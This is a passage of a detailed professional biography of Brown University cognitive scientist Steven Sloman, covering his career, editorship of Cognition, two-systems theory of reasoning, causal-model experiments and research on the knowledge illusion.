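# Steven Sloman: a professional biography of the Brown University cognitive scientist

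## Who is Steven Sloman, and how did his career run?

Steven A. Sloman is a cognitive scientist who has taught at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, since 1992. (He is not Aaron Sloman, the British philosopher of artificial intelligence.) He has studied thinking through experiments, computer models and philosophical argument. Psychologists mostly know him for a 1996 paper in which he argued that people reason with two different systems, and for *Causal Models*, a book on how people think about cause and effect. General readers are more likely to know *The Knowledge Illusion*, in which he and his former student Philip Fernbach argue that we mistake other people's knowledge for our own. In recent years he has also commented on AI, and he advises the Artificiality Institute, a group that studies how people live and think with AI.

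Sloman says on his Brown University page that his outlook comes from philosophy, computational models of how people process information, and watching how people respond to political events. He began working with computer models in graduate school, but the titles of his papers don't mention politics until around 2013.

### Toronto, Stanford and Michigan

Sloman grew up in Toronto, according to AbeBooks' author page, *Steven A. Sloman*, and earned his first degree at the University of Toronto in 1986. A psychologist who taught there in the mid-1970s recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that it was then the leading place to study human learning and memory, with Endel Tulving at the centre of a large group. In 1988, Sloman published a paper with Tulving and three others on fragment completion, a task in which people fill in the missing letters of a word.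 People do better at this if they have recently seen the whole word, and they studied how that advantage fades.

Sloman did his PhD in psychology at Stanford from 1986 to 1990, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, according to the Sloman Lab.

It is unclear who supervised Sloman's doctorate. Brown lists the degree without an adviser. The bookseller World of Books writes in *Steven Sloman* that he "trained under" Amos Tversky, the psychologist who, with Daniel Kahneman, catalogued the systematic errors in people's judgements. A sales blurb is weak evidence, and "trained under" need not mean that Tversky supervised the thesis. The claim does fit some of Sloman's later work. In 2004 he published with Yuval Rottenstreich, Craig Fox and others on how the judged probability of an event changes when someone spells out its parts, a question Tversky had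 opened. Sloman had earlier published with two other Stanford psychologists, Gordon Bower in 1991 (on memory for lists) and David Rumelhart in 1992. The joint chapter with Rumelhart shows that the two worked together, but not whether Rumelhart had a formal role in the PhD.

### Rumelhart and the networks that forget

Rumelhart helped make neural networks a serious way of modelling the mind. A neural network is a computer model that learns associations by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a version in which many such units excite and inhibit one another, and the model's knowledge is stored in the connections. A year later Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their account of backpropagation, a training method. After the network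 produces an answer, the program compares it with the right one and works backwards from the error, shifting each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

The rival approach was to write programs that follow explicit symbolic rules. To make such a program add, a programmer writes out the procedure: add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move left. Anyone can read the steps, and the program can add numbers it has never been given before. Someone building a network instead shows it sums and their answers repeatedly, until its connections reach strengths that produce the right outputs. The network may then handle new or damaged inputs that resemble the old ones, which rule-based programs do badly. But no part of it contains a rule of addition, and no single connection stores "3 + 1 = 4", because every sum uses the same connections.

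Because of that sharing, training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, Robert French (1999) describes an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the seventeen single-digit sums that contain a one until it got them all right, and then on the seventeen that contain a two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and after fifteen rounds the network could not answer any of the first set correctly.

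People do not forget like this. French compares the network result with a 1959 study in which Barnes and Underwood had volunteers pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. In the network, learning the twos moved the connections to strengths that suited the twos, and nothing kept them near the strengths that had suited the ones. This mattered to psychologists of memory as well as to engineers. Critics took it to mean that such networks could not remember individual episodes at all. *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* (Kortge, 1990) tried to answer that criticism with a new training rule.

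Sloman and Rumelhart offered a different remedy in a 1992 chapter, *Reducing interference in distributed memories through episodic gating*, published in a volume honouring William Estes, who had supervised Rumelhart's doctorate. A gate is a network unit that opens or closes the path for other units' signals. As the title suggests, Sloman and Rumelhart tied the gates to episodes, so that learning one thing would leave most of the stored memory of another unchanged. French places the chapter among the attempts to cut the overlap between memories, which reduces overwriting. He adds that "localist" representations in effect emerge from this architecture, meaning that each memory has units more or less to itself.

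It also sacrifices some of the networks' ability to generalise, which French attributes to the same sharing that causes the forgetting. He notes that a related fix, in which only a few units are active for any item, made networks worse at handling new cases. He gives the Sloman and Rumelhart chapter a single sentence, finds two other models of its kind more interesting, and favours a pair of linked networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage. The chapter was a modest contribution to a crowded field. It probably matters more for understanding Sloman than for the history of neural networks, because it means he had worked on these systems himself and knew what they were good at before he made any claims about how people reason.

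He did not continue with the engineering, but he kept returning to the contrast. A short commentary he wrote in 1993 was titled *Do simple associations lead to systematic reasoning?* In 1994 he and Edward Smith compared sorting things into categories by similarity with sorting them by rule. In the 1996 paper, he argued that human reasoning uses both association and rules.

### Brown

Biographies of Sloman give his department three different names, though he has had only one job. The publisher's note at TextbookRush lists it as Cognitive and Linguistic Sciences. Later biographies, such as *Steven Sloman* on Brown University's professional-education pages, list it as Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences. The department is now called Cognitive and Psychological Sciences, though its course codes still begin with CLPS.

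The grants on Brown's list give a fair outline of Sloman's work there, which moved from categories to causal reasoning and then to how poorly people understand the causes they think they know. From 1996 to 1999 he shared $420,000 from the National Institute of Mental Health with Barbara Malt to study concepts and the boundaries of categories. Much of that work was about whether the names people give to everyday objects match the way they group those objects in thought. NASA then paid $460,201 for research on causal reasoning between 2001 and 2004, and the National Science Foundation gave $300,000 from 2005 for a project that treated choice as intervention, meaning that a person who chooses sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Some funders had practical aims. Unilever wanted consumer products that would prompt causal reasoning, and Rhode Island Hospital funded a project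 on how junior doctors hand over their patients. By 2013 the John Templeton Foundation and Fuller Theological Seminary were supporting, with $270,000, a project called "Opening minds by exposing the illusion of understanding".

His teaching moved in the same direction. He developed a concentration (Brown's word for a major) in Behavioral Decision Sciences, which began in 2018. He was still heading it when a student journalist interviewed him for the *Brown Political Review* (Reynolds, *Living in a Vacuum of Ignorance*). His courses include *Making Decisions*, *Collective Cognition*, a senior seminar for the concentration, and a course for engineers on the psychology of strategic decisions. In 2023–2024 he chaired the Faculty Executive Committee, which represents Brown's professors in the running of the university. He is also a fellow of The Policy Lab at Brown.

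### Editing *Cognition*

His biggest job outside Brown was editing *Cognition*, one of the main journals of the field. Brown dates his term as editor-in-chief from 2015 to 2018. His opening editorial, *The changing face of Cognition*, confirms the start date, since it appeared in the journal at the beginning of 2015. The end date is less certain, because his successor took over on 1 January 2020, according to UC Davis' *Tamara Swaab appointed Editor-in-Chief for Cognition*, which leaves 2019 unexplained. He may have stayed on until she was ready.

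Sloman's editorship began badly. The special issue accompanying his opening editorial was supposed to show where the science was heading, but only one of its 19 authors was a woman. Three psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, Klatzky, Holt and Behrmann (2015), objected in *The representation of women in cognition*. They noted that women had earned more than half of recent American doctorates in cognitive psychology, and doubted that chance explained the imbalance. Of the three previous special issues, only the one with a woman as co-editor had a near-equal split of men and women. They added that three of the journal's eight associate editors were women, so the problem lay in the choice of contributors to these issues.

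Sloman printed a reply beside their letter. "I take full responsibility for that and I regret it," he wrote, and he promised that it would not happen again while he was editor. He did question what share of women would count as right. He argued that American figures are a poor benchmark for an international journal, and that some of the authors came from outside the disciplines the critics had counted. That is reasonable, but with a share of one in nineteen the choice of benchmark hardly mattered, and Sloman himself said that the issue "clearly got it wrong".

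The other dispute of his term was over the journal's open-access fee. *Cognition* let authors publish free of charge behind a subscription or pay $2,150 to make the article open to everyone. The Stanford Daily reported that David Barner of UC San Diego and Jesse Snedeker of Harvard led a petition to lower the fee. Sloman and his fellow editors polled their editorial board, and more than 60% of its members answered. Most were content with Elsevier, the journal's publisher, but there was striking agreement that the fee was too high. The editors reported this to Elsevier and asked it to lower the fee.

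They got a fund instead. Authors with limited means whose articles were accepted after 1 May 2016 could apply for a discount, and the editor-in-chief would decide in consultation with the publisher. Sloman, Kim, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) defended the deal in *Introducing a fund for open-access fees*, arguing that Elsevier's initial sum was roughly what it would have cost to lower everyone's fee to the level of prominent fully open journals, and that a fund steers the money to those who need it most. The psychologist Alex Holcombe criticised the editors' response in detail on his blog and hoped that researchers would get a better outcome next time. Campaigners were understandably unhappy, since the list price did not change, authors had one week after acceptance to ask for help, and only 14% of the journal's articles in 2015 had been open in this way. The editors called the fund a compromise,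 which seems about right.

### Honours, collaborators and books

Brown lists four elected fellowships for Sloman: the Association for Psychological Science (under its former name, the American Psychological Society) in 2009, the Eastern Psychological Association in 2010, and both the Cognitive Science Society and the Society of Experimental Psychologists in 2019. In 2009 he was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, in a post named after Robert Glushko. In 2020 he held the Distinguished Visiting Chair in Behavioural Sciences that the business school INSEAD runs with Sorbonne University.

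Sloman has done nearly all his work with others, including a few long-term collaborators. Philip Fernbach studied philosophy at Williams College before earning his doctorate with Sloman at Brown, and is now a professor of marketing at the University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business. He and Sloman have published together since 2009, first on how people learn about causes and later on how they overestimate their own understanding. David Lagnado, a psychologist at University College London, was Sloman's main collaborator on causal reasoning, from experiments in 2004 to a long review of the subject in 2015. Nathaniel Rabb, a Brown alumnus, works with Sloman on collective thinking. They published experiments on it in 2016, and their paper *Radical Collective Intelligence and the Reimagining of Cognitive Science* later introduced a journal issue on the topic. Semir Tatlidil, whom the Sloman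 Lab lists as a sixth-year doctoral student, studies how people form abstract representations of causal events and hopes to use causal models to make robots better at solving problems.

Sloman has written or edited four books. The first, *Similarity and Symbols in Human Thinking* (1998), is a collection he edited with Lance Rips, although Pan Macmillan's *Steven Sloman* credits him as its author. Oxford University Press published *Causal Models: How People Think About the World and Its Alternatives* in 2005, and Riverhead published *The Knowledge Illusion: Why We Never Think Alone*, which he wrote with Fernbach, in 2017. The latest is *The Cost of Conviction: How Our Deepest Values Lead Us Astray* (2025). While he was still finishing it, he told Reynolds it was a decision-making textbook more than anything else.

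## How does Sloman think individuals reason?

Around the time Sloman stopped building neural networks, some psychologists modelled human reasoning as association, and others modelled it as working through symbols one step at a time. In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), Sloman proposed that people have a system for each kind of reasoning. His later work on causes began from people's knowledge of what would happen if someone intervened, which association alone cannot supply.

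### The associative and rule-based systems

The associative system relies on similarity and on which things have tended to occur together. Someone who meets a dog that looks like one that once bit them immediately feels wary, and may not know why. The rule-based system works with symbols, and its rules contain variables, so they apply to any subject matter. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. A person who reasons this way can usually explain the steps. In Sloman's account, both systems can work on a problem at the same time, and the rule-based system can suppress the associative answer but cannot get rid of it completely.

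The distinction was old, and Sloman listed predecessors going back to Freud. He admitted that rules are so expressive that anyone can redescribe an associative process as following some rule, so an experimenter watching a person reach an answer cannot tell which system produced it. Sloman therefore looked for problems on which the two systems disagree. A problem meets his test, Criterion S, when a person believes two contradictory answers at once. He used "belief" loosely, to include a feeling that a response is appropriate. The philosopher Joshua Mugg explains the logic in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis* (2013): a single reasoning system cannot give contradictory outputs for one input, so if both answers persist together, there must be more than one system.

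Sloman's best-known example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When people are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, about 80% to 90% choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable than the first.

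In Sloman's view, the description of Linda resembles a feminist far more than a bank teller, and the associative system responds to that resemblance. The rule-based system can apply the law of probability. He was interested in how people who accept the law still feel drawn to the wrong answer. He said he felt this pull himself, and he quoted the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer while "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", shouting that Linda can't just be a bank teller.

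He found a less familiar case in his experiments on categories, published in 1998. He asked people to assume that every piece of electronic equipment has a made-up property, "magnetic picofluctuation", and then to judge the probability that every piece of audio equipment has it. The average answer was 0.89. For kitchen appliances it was 0.76, even among people who had said that all kitchen appliances are electronic. Both answers should be 1 by the rule of category membership. In interviews afterwards, people agreed that there was a good reason to answer 1, but they also thought their lower answers were sensible and could not explain why.

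### Is it really two systems?

In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, a reply printed alongside Sloman's article, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) liked the general idea but thought that Sloman had merged several distinctions that do not coincide. Their example was the Bayesian network, a kind of probabilistic model that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed. Such a network balances many soft constraints at once, which Sloman treated as a sign of association, but it also explicitly follows the rules of probability, which makes it rule-based. They also noted that Sloman described rule-based reasoning as sequential, although the right answer to the Linda problem requires applying only one rule once. Gigerenzer and Regier advised him to use one definition consistently, for instance by calling an inference associative only if shared features or closeness in time can account for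 it.

They also doubted that the Linda problem shows a clash of systems. Between 30% and 40% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, which is a natural reading when the other option mentions feminism. Another 18% or so seem to read the longer option as asking how likely Linda is to be a feminist, given that she is a bank teller. Choosing the longer option is not a mistake on either reading. This is a good objection to the finding that 80% to 90% of people answer wrongly, though perhaps not a complete one. The percentages for the two readings come from different studies, but even added together they fall short of that figure. A misreading also doesn't easily explain Gould's experience, since he understood the question and still felt drawn to the longer option.

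Their more general point, that a person may be torn between two sets of rules, is harder to answer. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test an if-then statement. Most choose cards that are wrong under propositional logic, and Sloman attributed such choices to association. But other formal theories, based on how informative each card is likely to be, can justify the same choices. Someone who sees the merit of both answers would then meet Criterion S using rules alone.

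Gigerenzer and Regier made a similar argument about the three-doors puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Whether switching helps depends on how one assumes the host behaves, and people can see a case for each answer. Sloman excluded this puzzle from his evidence by comparing it with two visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after one measures them. The Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing, flips between two orientations, and nobody sees both at once. Sloman asked five colleagues which illusion each problem felt like. All five said that the Linda problem was like the Müller-Lyer lines and the three-doors puzzle was like the cube, so only the Linda problem involved two beliefs at the same time.

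Mugg was unimpressed by a poll of five professional psychologists, who were not naive subjects. He argued that in all of Sloman's examples, people may hold one belief and then the other. For the kitchen appliance example, he suggested instead that people may be unsure whether every appliance is electronic (a manual egg beater isn't), which would make a lower probability reasonable. Sloman included only people who had said that all appliances are electronic, which weakens this explanation, though people can say so without being certain. Mugg proposed a test to settle the matter. If the associative answer persists after someone has accepted the right one, suppressing it should take effort, so people who have changed their minds about Linda should do worse on a demanding task immediately afterwards than people who have not. However, the test depends on the theory that self-control draws on a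 limited supply, which has fared badly in replications.

Later experiments challenged the idea that logical answers need deliberation. *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic* (Jarrett, 2016) describes work by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, who asked people to answer reasoning problems immediately and then let them reconsider. To prevent deliberation before the first answer, they set tight deadlines and gave people something else to hold in mind. People still frequently gave logical first answers, quickly and with high confidence.

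In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys says he thinks the evidence is against what he calls exclusivity, theorists' assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. Many people seem to have learned simple logical and probabilistic principles so well that they apply them intuitively.

Sloman's version is less vulnerable to this objection than some others because he defined his systems by how they compute, and a well-practised rule is still a rule when someone applies it quickly. But if intuition can produce both the logical answer and the tempting one, a person can feel torn before deliberating, and Criterion S no longer shows that two systems are at work. The test still seems a good way to find problems that pull people toward two conflicting answers, but it is much weaker evidence about where those answers come from.

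### From "associative" to "intuitive"

Most readers know the idea of two reasoning systems from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which popularised the names System 1 and System 2, coined earlier by Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Sloman's associative system corresponds roughly to System 1 and his rule-based system to System 2, and textbooks often group them together. The match is imperfect because Kahneman distinguishes his systems mainly by speed and effort, while Sloman distinguishes his by the kind of computation they perform. For example, Sloman allowed that rule-based processing can be unconscious, whereas System 2 is usually described as deliberate and effortful.

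Other theorists have dropped the word "system". Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the distinction against a long list of critics, but they write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead. They quote Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul's complaint that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity", which is close to Gigerenzer and Regier's criticism of Sloman in 1996.

Sloman continued to argue that people have two systems of reasoning, but he changed his case for them. In 1996 he seemed to count the Müller-Lyer illusion as support. In a 2002 version of the paper, *Two Systems of Reasoning*, he took the illusion to show only that perception and knowledge are separate, which is compatible with a single reasoning system. There he described the theory as an account of a tension readers feel, when a classic experiment tricks them, between their intuitions and the beliefs they consider rational.

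In 2007 Barbey and Sloman also used the theory to explain why people do so badly on a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of women in a group have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. People have to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, and many, including doctors, guess far too high. The answer is easier to see if you imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer and eight of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the chance is 8 in 103, or just under 8%. Barbey and Sloman argued that such counts help because they show how the groups fit inside one another, which lets the rule-based system work with the groups directly.

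Sloman was still using the two-system framework in 2014, when he contributed a chapter titled "Two Systems of Reasoning: An Update" to Sherman, Gawronski and Trope's *Dual-Process Theories of the Social Mind*. By the time of *The Knowledge Illusion*, he was calling the two systems intuition and deliberation. These terms are easier for general readers and commit him to less about how each system works.

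### Seeing and doing

In 1996 Sloman assigned knowledge of causal mechanisms to the rule-based system but said little about how people use that knowledge. He tried to explain this in *Causal Models* (2005), which draws most on Pearl, whose *Causality* (2000) gave a mathematical account of the difference between observing something and bringing it about.

Take a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop, and it also brings storms. The needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose that pressure is low on one day in five, that storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and that the barometer is always accurate. Someone who sees a low needle can infer low pressure, and should expect a storm with probability 0.7. Now suppose that someone forces the needle down with a finger. The needle's position no longer carries any information about the pressure, so the chance of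 a storm is whatever it was before anyone touched the barometer:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

Pearl represents the situation as a diagram with one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. Someone who only observes the needle leaves the diagram unchanged and reasons back along the arrow to the pressure. Someone who moves the needle with a finger has to erase every arrow that points into it, because the finger has replaced its usual cause, and then work out what follows. Pearl writes this intervention as *do*(needle = low). A learner who had stored only the association between low needles and storms could not tell the two cases apart.

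Sloman and Lagnado tested whether ordinary people reason this way by asking them to imagine that things had gone otherwise, which on Pearl's account is an intervention made in thought. *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (2002) presented four studies, and *Do We "do"?* (2005) extended the work to six. In one scenario with three billiard balls, ball 1's movement causes ball 2 to move, and ball 2's movement causes ball 3 to move. The question is whether ball 1 would still move if ball 2 could not. By the logic of intervention it would, because holding ball 2 still does not affect the ball that normally hits it, while ball 3 would stay where it is. In what Sloman and Lagnado call "undoing", a person who imagines an effect away does not treat its absence as evidence about its usual cause.

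They compared this with the plain if-then wording "if ball 1 moves, then ball 2 moves." Elementary logic gives the opposite result for this wording. If ball 2 is not moving, ball 1 cannot be moving either, or the statement would be false. With causal wording, a large majority of people reasoned as Pearl's account predicts. With if-then wording, answers showed no consistent pattern, probably because "if" leaves open what kind of connection the speaker means.

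In other scenarios, Sloman and Lagnado directly compared observation with intervention. In one, component A of a rocket ship makes component B move. When people were told that B was *prevented* from moving, they tended to think that A would keep going. When they were told only that B was not moving, they more often inferred that A had stopped too. This is the same distinction as in the barometer example. It is the strongest part of the evidence, because a theory that treats the two questions alike cannot explain the different answers.

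In its strictest form, the idea implies that whenever people imagine an effect changed, they leave all of its causes as they were. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2009), in *Causal Explanations in Counterfactual Reasoning*, judged that experiments, including those of Sloman and Lagnado, had given this only mixed support. People might hesitate to reason this way about a firing squad in which an officer gives a signal and two soldiers shoot a prisoner. If one of them had not shot, would the prisoner have survived? On Pearl's account, the prisoner would still have died because the other soldier would have fired. But one might reason that a trained soldier who held fire had probably received no signal, in which case nobody fired. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston built a rival theory around this sort of backward reasoning. People seem capable of both kinds of reasoning, and which one they use probably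 depends a good deal on how they read the question.

In *Causality in Thought*, Sloman and Lagnado (2015) still recommended Pearl's diagrams as the best standard of good causal reasoning, but called them an incomplete description of how people think. They put more weight on mechanisms, stories and mental simulation, in which a person imagines a process unfolding from beginning to end.

### Forgetting the other causes

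Simulation may help to explain a mistake that Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman studied between 2009 and 2011. Suppose that a cause produces some effect with probability 0.6, and that other causes, working independently, produce it with probability 0.3. If the cause is present, the probability of the effect is

0.6 + 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.72

where the subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both would have done the job. Someone who imagines only the cause in front of them will say 0.6. They have estimated its power correctly and forgotten everything else.

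Reasoning backwards from the effect is different. If the cause is present half the time, the effect occurs with probability 0.51, and a person who sees the effect should put the probability of the cause at 0.36 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.71. Someone who forgot about other causes would say 1, because they would think nothing else could have produced the effect.

To find out whether people make these errors, the researchers asked for each judgement in two versions, one that left other causes open and one that ruled them out. When other causes are ruled out, a careful reasoner should judge the effect less likely in a prediction and the cause more likely in a diagnosis. The first experiment used 265 mental health practitioners on a training course. Some estimated how likely a woman with depression was to show lethargy, and others how likely a woman with lethargy was to have depression. In the other two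 experiments, Brown students judged plans for reaching goals and cases in which something passes from one thing to another, such as an addiction from mother to baby.

| Average rating | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, no other causes | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, no other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (scale 1–10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals (0–100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
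| Students, transmission (0–100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

People made nearly the same predictions whether or not anything else could have caused the effect, as though they had never considered other causes. Their diagnoses rose each time other causes were ruled out. In the student experiments, the strength of the other causes also affected diagnoses but not predictions. "People are often myopic," Fernbach said when Brown University (2010) announced the results. Earlier psychologists, including Tversky and Kahneman, had suggested that people overrate predictions relative to diagnoses because reasoning forwards comes more naturally. These experiments point to the opposite error, since people's predictions were too low even though predicting is easier.

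The error can make people too hopeful or too gloomy. If a doctor considers only the heart when forecasting how long a patient with heart failure will live, the forecast will be too optimistic because other illnesses can also kill the patient. A student who judges their chance of getting a job based on only one research project will be too pessimistic because they have left out future projects.

A second 2011 paper by the same three researchers, *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, found that weak evidence for an outcome can even make people think it less likely. Suppose an outcome has a 30% chance of happening anyway, and someone learns of an extra cause with a 10% chance of producing it. The probability should rise to 37%, but a person who now thinks only about the weak cause may say something closer to 10%. The researchers found roughly this pattern when they asked about public policies. People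 who read a weak reason to expect a policy to succeed rated success less likely than people who had read nothing, although others judged the same information to be supportive.

The researchers proposed that people predict by simulating forward from the cause they have in mind, which doesn't bring other causes to mind. To diagnose, people have to ask what else might explain the evidence. The researchers conceded that people might instead take a question about depression and lethargy to mean lethargy *due to depression*, and so be correctly answering a slightly different question. The researchers thought this reading unlikely and worded their questions to discourage it, but they did not rule it out.

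However, diagnosis does not reliably make people think of other explanations. When Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) gave people a diagnostic problem and let them look up the figures needed to solve it, most did not look for information about the alternative hypothesis unprompted. The difference between the tasks may matter. The practitioners already knew many reasons why a person might be lethargic and only needed to be reminded of them. People solving a statistical problem like the one about cancer screening have to realise that a figure for the alternative exists and is worth finding, which is much harder.

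## Why does he say that we never think alone?

If people predict by mentally simulating a mechanism, their predictions can be no better than their knowledge of it. That knowledge is usually thin, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 with experiments on household objects. Sloman later used their result to argue that most of what we think we know is in other people's heads.

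### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's account of it, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated themselves less on facts such as capital cities, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the illusion is more than general overconfidence.

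There are several explanations for this. One is that people may confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, and an answer about short-range radio waves wouldn't help. Someone who rates their understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking of how to use one.

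Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report a more awkward result in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. They asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the devices people hadn't explained as well as for the one they had. In a later experiment, people who tried to explain one thing became less sure that they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A control group who copied out a text also lowered their ratings slightly, so some of the usual drop comes from asking the same question twice. The rest may come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. On average, people who explained speedometers raised their rating for speedometers and lowered their ratings for everything else.

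### Mistaking access for possession

In *The Knowledge Illusion*, Sloman and Fernbach argue that we depend on other people's knowledge because one person can remember so little. In Cook's *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview for Scientific American, Sloman cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Thomas Landauer that people retain about one gigabyte of information, a fraction of what fits on a flash drive. We manage because we divide up knowledge, much as we divide up other work. Most drivers don't understand gearboxes, but they know where to find a mechanic. Sloman uses the term "community of knowledge" for the people and things that hold the knowledge we rely on.

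For most purposes it doesn't matter whether a piece of knowledge is in your head or someone else's, as long as you can get at it. Sloman and Fernbach argue that people therefore don't keep track of where knowledge is, and assume that they know what others know when they only have access to it. This mistake is the knowledge illusion. In an extract from the book, published in Nautilus as *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (2017), they compare it with what economists call the curse of knowledge, the reverse mistake of assuming that others know what you know. For example, someone who taps out a tune is surprised when listeners can't name it, because the tapper can hear the melody and forgets that nobody else can.

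"Thinking isn't done by individuals; it is done by communities," Sloman told Cook. He bases this partly on shared intentionality, in which two agents have the same goal and each knows that the other has it. When a parent and child build a sandcastle together, each knows that the other is trying to build it too, so one can help if the other runs into trouble. Sloman thinks animals that hunt in packs lack this kind of shared goal. He cites experiments in which young children share mental states easily but chimpanzees cannot.

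People clearly depend on what others know, and whether a group literally thinks is partly a question of what "think" means. But experiments can test whether people confuse other people's knowledge with their own.

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb tested this with invented natural phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Participants read a brief description that did not explain the phenomenon. Some read that scientists understood it, others that scientists did not, and everyone rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they did not, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

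The second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not explain it to others because it was a government secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the scientists' knowledge was open, 1.63 when they had none, and 1.77 when it was secret. Sloman and Rabb concluded that the effect occurs only when people can, at least in principle, get the explanation.

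Sloman and Rabb ran two more experiments to rule out other possible reasons for the effect. One was that people claim to understand so as not to look stupid. They reasoned that this pressure should be weaker when a phenomenon is supposed to be hard to grasp, but telling 244 people that the phenomena were easy or hard made no difference to the effect. The other was that people mistook the description for an explanation. In the last experiment, Sloman and Rabb shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that describing a phenomenon does not explain it. The difference shrank but did not disappear (2.10 against 1.90).

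These effects are small, and ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone thought they understood helium rain. People may also be using "understand" loosely, to include what they could easily find out. If so, they are right to give a higher rating when an explanation is available, and the secrecy result doesn't show confusion. Sloman seems to half accept this. When he told Cook that people feel smarter around Google, he added that they should, as long as they have access to it. Still, the pattern is not limited to Americans. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, found it in China too.

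The overconfidence is harder to excuse in an experiment that Sloman and Fernbach describe in the Nautilus extract, because it cost people money. They had one group search the internet for answers to simple questions about finance, such as what a stock share is. The group then played an investment game in which the answers were no help, and could bet on how well they would do. They bet a lot more than people who had not searched, did no better, and ended up with less money.

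They and Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin also asked doctors and nurses on Reddit about patients who look up their symptoms before an appointment. The medical staff said that these patients knew hardly more than others but were very confident, which could lead them to reject a diagnosis. This is much weaker evidence, because it consists only of the staff's impressions of patients. Ward later published eight studies of his own. Emily Reynolds (2021) summarises them for the British Psychological Society in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, and her title gives the main result.

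### Does explaining a policy moderate people's views?

The best-known application of these ideas is to politics. Many voters have strong views on complicated policies without knowing much about how they would work. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Sloman and a fourth researcher suspected that these strong views depended on a false sense of understanding, so that people who tried to explain a policy would become more moderate.

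In their first experiment, 198 Americans recruited online rated how well they understood six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a flat tax, and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained in detail how two of the policies work and rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The researchers also measured how extreme people's positions on the policies were, using the distance from the midpoint of another seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

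These people might have toned down their answers because they had just given a poor explanation and felt the researchers expected a change. The other 111 therefore gave their positions only after explaining, when they had no earlier answer to retreat from. Their average extremity was 1.19, also below the first group's starting point.

The second experiment tested whether explaining a policy had an effect beyond that of thinking harder about it. Of the 112 people in the analysis, 47 explained how policies work and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Only the explainers became more moderate. People can give plenty of reasons while knowing very little, because a reason can appeal to a value or to something they have heard.

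In the third experiment, people could keep a 20-cent bonus or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons for their position were more likely to donate than people who had tried to explain how the policy would work.

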